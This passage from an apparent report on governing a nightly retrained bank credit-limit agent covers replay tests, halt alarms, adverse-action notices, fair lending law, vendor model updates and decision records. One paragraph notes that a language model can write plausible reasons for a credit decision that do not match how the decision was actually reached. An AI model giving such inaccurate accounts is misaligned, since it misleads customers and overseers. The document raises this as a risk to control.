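Before launch, independent reviewers replay the procedure on two periods, January 2007 to December 2010 and January 2019 to December 2022. They begin each replay with a model trained only on data the bank had at the start of the period. They then feed in each night's data in order, with the alarms running, and withhold every outcome until the day it would have arrived. Each replay has 1,461 updates, which the bank cannot run in parallel because each version of the model starts from the one before. At 20 minutes an update, a replay takes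 about 20 days.

The main result of the 2008 replay is how much credit the agent adds between the start of the trouble and the alarm that stops it. The plan allows $50 million, or about 14 weeks at the maximum rate. Card losses climbed over roughly two years, so the reviewers have to fix the starting date in advance, or they could pick one that makes the alarm look fast.

The danger in the 2020 replay is that the agent learns from a year of government support. In the earlier example, this led a retrained model to predict 100 defaults among heavy users when 200 occurred. Under the plan, the agent's estimate of their default rate could fall from 10% to no lower than 7.5%, so it would predict at least 150 defaults. That is still too low, but retraining also stops when the estimate reaches this lower bound, and a person must then ask why heavy users suddenly look so safe.

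Both replays have limits. If the bank didn't record in 2007 all the inputs the model uses today, reviewers can test only a reduced version of the model. Card law also changed in 2009, so customers and lenders might respond differently today.

Once the agent is running, these alarms apply:

| Trigger | What halts | Who is called |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2% of any input is missing, or its population stability index exceeds 0.25 | That night's update | Data team, the next morning |
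| A candidate falls outside the permitted range, or five in a row fail the gate | All retraining | Head of validation, the same day |
| More than 551 of a month's 10,000 tracked accounts miss an early payment, when 500 is normal | All retraining and all limit increases | Head of credit risk, the same day |
| The caps reject more than 5% of the agent's requests, when 1% is normal | The agent and all retraining | Duty credit officer, within 30 minutes |
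| The version in use fails a behavioural test | The agent and all retraining | Duty credit officer and compliance, within 30 minutes |

The missed-payment alarm would detect a rise from 5% to 6% about 98% of the time, assuming that customers miss payments independently. The plan still relies on the caps to handle defaults that give no early sign.

When the agent halts, the bank discards any limit changes it has not yet applied. It then uses the fallback's two fixed rules on increases and missed payments. The head of validation has to approve a restart. The bank rehearses the switch to the fallback every quarter.

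For the first six months, the agent manages only 40,000 accounts, with a tenth of the daily increases. The approval then expires unless independent reviewers renew it.

### Reasons for adverse decisions

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require US lenders to give customers specific reasons for adverse credit decisions, whatever the model risk guidance covers. Cutting one customer's card limit or refusing a requested increase normally counts as an adverse decision, but leaving a limit unchanged when nobody asked for an increase does not. Regulation B also excludes action on an account currently behind on payments, so the fallback's cuts would usually need no notice under that regulation.

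A bank that cuts a customer's credit limit must state the principal reasons, and saying that the customer's score was too low is not enough. The bank must send a notice within 30 days of the cut. It can either give the reasons in the notice or tell the customer that they have 60 days to ask for them. If the customer asks, the bank has another 30 days to reply. The bank may therefore be explaining a decision 120 days later, when 120 newer versions have followed the one that made it.

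The current version may give the wrong reasons for a decision even if it would make the same one. Suppose a customer uses more than half of their limit and has recently applied for credit elsewhere. On March 5, the model starts from a 2% default risk, adds 5 points for heavy use and adds nothing for the applications. By March 12, retraining has changed the model so that it adds 1 point for heavy use and 4 for the applications. Both versions estimate a 7% risk and cut the limit. If the bank uses the current version to write its letter on March 12, the letter will give the applications as the main reason, although they had no effect on the March 5 decision.

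The bank should therefore calculate the reasons for each decision when the agent makes it and store them with the decision. If the agent is built on a language model, the language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match how the default model reached its estimate. It would be safer to take the reasons from the stored calculation and use the language model only to put them into plain words.

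In a 2022 circular, the CFPB warned lenders that using a complex algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with many other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* reports that these included a 2022 opinion on unfavourable changes to existing credit, which would have applied to cuts in card limits.

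The withdrawals removed the CFPB's interpretations but left the Act and the regulation in force. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A bank that could not explain its agent's decisions would therefore still face legal risk, though perhaps less pressure from the CFPB.

### Fair lending law after the 2026 rule

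The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people who receive public assistance and people who have in good faith used their rights under federal consumer credit law. Every version of the agent must comply, including one that runs for a single night and changes 2,000 limits.

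Retraining could cause the bank to break this law unintentionally. Card customers have a legal right to dispute billing errors. Suppose customers who dispute a charge default slightly more often, and the agent learns to cut their limits. The pattern may be real and may improve the model's accuracy, but the bank would be penalising customers for using a protected right. The gate can test for this with pairs of profiles that differ only in whether the customer has disputed a charge, and reject any version that gives the two different limits. The bank also has to keep such facts out of the agent's notes, because a test of the default model alone would miss them there.

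Under Regulation B, a lender may use age in a credit score only if it has validated the scoring system with accepted statistical methods and revalidates it periodically. Even then, the lender may not count old age against an applicant. The duty to validate is binding, unlike the model risk guidance. It is unclear whether a version that has passed only an automatic gate would satisfy that duty, so the simplest course is to leave age out of the score.

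The law on unintended effects changed in 2026. Until then, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", which let customers challenge a neutral factor that disproportionately harmed a protected group. For example, they could have challenged an agent that learned to give lower limits to people who shop at certain stores, if most of those shoppers shared a national origin. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from April, removes the test on the grounds that the Act does not authorise such claims. The rule takes effect on July 21.

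The new rule leaves deliberate discrimination illegal, including the intentional use of a neutral factor as a substitute for race. That distinction is hard to apply to online retraining, because people chose the update procedure but not the factor. If monitoring showed that a factor was acting as a substitute for race and managers kept that version of the model anyway, a court might infer intent. This is speculation, because no court appears to have decided such a case.

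The rule may not last. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows claims based on effects, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on May 27, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination and would lose business if lenders stopped checking. National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* reports that the suit did not ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the rule taking effect.

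The Act protects lenders that relied on the rule in good faith if a court strikes it down, but it doesn't protect them from claims under state law. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that included unfair effects of its automated underwriting.

A bank would be sensible to keep comparing the agent's treatment of different groups. The comparison can reveal a factor that stands in for a protected characteristic, and the bank would need the results if the law changed back. Regulation B generally stops card issuers from asking customers their race, so the bank would have to estimate it from names and addresses, which makes the comparison less precise.

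### Vendor models that change without notice

So far the bank has controlled every part of the agent, but in practice it may rent the language model from a vendor that can update it remotely. Suppose a customer writes that they are "between jobs". The old model would have recorded a temporary change in income, but the updated one records unemployment, so the agent cuts the customer's credit limit. The bank retrained nothing that night, so its version log doesn't show why the limit was cut.

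For vendor models within the scope of SR 26-2, sound practice includes understanding a model's design, development data and performance, and monitoring whether it stays accurate. The Federal Reserve's text states that vendors might not share their code, but it does not address updates that vendors make without notice.

A bank also has to manage its relationship with the vendor. On September 11, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration proposed new guidance on third-party risk to replace the 2023 version. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when carrying out regulated banking activities. A bank would therefore be responsible if a vendor's update led it to give customers the wrong reasons for a decision.

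The proposal is less detailed than the 2023 guidance and would drop its lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring vendors. It would describe a full vendor inventory as something that "may be useful", and examiners would give weight to a bank's reasonable judgement of its own risks. Like the model risk guidance, the new text would not be binding.

Banks would concentrate on "higher-risk" relationships, those whose disruption could cause a non-trivial violation of law or, with material likelihood, material harm to the bank's finances. "Disruption" fits an outage better than a silent update, after which the service keeps running but its answers change. A bank could still class its language model vendor as higher-risk because an outage would stop the agent, but the definition may lead it to plan for outages rather than silent updates. The agencies could fix this by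 adding unannounced changes to the definition. They have extended the comment period from November 16 to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and plan to rescind the 2023 guidance once the new text is final.

The best protection is a contract that lets the bank stay on a fixed version and guarantees notice before the vendor retires it. A new version would then count as a change outside the change plan, and the bank would test it before switching. A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small one may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Regulators say core providers, the firms that run banks' main account systems, sometimes give banks little transparency (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). Under their proposed guidance, banks could work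 together on vendor risk, so several small banks could share the cost of testing one vendor's model.

The bank should also check for changes itself. It could send the same 1,000 invented customer messages to the vendor's model every night and compare the answers with stored ones. A language model's answers can vary without any update. If 1% of them normally differ, the bank would expect 10 differences a night, and an alarm set to sound above 20 would sound falsely about once every two years. An update that raised the share to 3% would trigger the alarm on the first night about 96% of the time. An update that affected only rare kinds of message could still go undetected.

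### Rebuilding a past decision

To explain a decision or defend it in court, the bank must be able to reconstruct it. That requires the model version, the data the agent read, the settings and the approvals. The settings include the caps, the agent's instructions and notes, and the versions of the supporting software. The approvals include the gate's results, the change plan in force that night and the names of the people who approved it.

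The bank must keep the exact data the agent used. If a credit bureau corrects a customer's record in May, the bank still needs the uncorrected record to explain a decision from March. It also has to store the vendor model's outputs, because it may be unable to rerun the model after the vendor replaces it.

Staff can repeat the decision using the saved weights, inputs and settings. If the bank also archives what went into each night's training, auditors can rebuild that version of the agent. Small differences between computers can alter the last digits of a result and change the decision in a case near the cut-off, so the bank should also store the original output.

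A year of records for the credit-line agent might take up this much space:

| Record | Each night | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| 200 values for each of 400,000 accounts, at 8 bytes each | 640 MB | 234 GB |
| The default model | 10 MB | 4 GB |
| 2,000 decisions, with reasons and vendor answers, at 20 KB each | 40 MB | 15 GB |
| Gate results, settings, notes and approvals | 10 MB | 4 GB |
| Total | 700 MB | About 256 GB |

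That would fit on an ordinary laptop, and at $0.02 per gigabyte a month, it would cost about $5 a month to store. For a language model with 8 billion weights at 2 bytes each, retrained every night, each version would take 16 GB. A year's 365 versions would take 5.8 TB and cost about $117 a month to store. A bank can easily afford that, so it has little excuse for not keeping every version.

Regulation B requires the bank to keep its records of an adverse decision for 25 months, but customers can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for up to five years, so keeping the records for five years is safer. Each night's record could include a digital fingerprint of the previous night's, so that if anyone later altered an old record, it would no longer match its fingerprint.

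The bank will not know whether its records are complete until someone tries to use them. Each month, auditors could choose 50 past decisions at random and rebuild them from the records. If all 50 match, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%. If all 600 decisions tested over a year match, the rate is probably below 0.5%.
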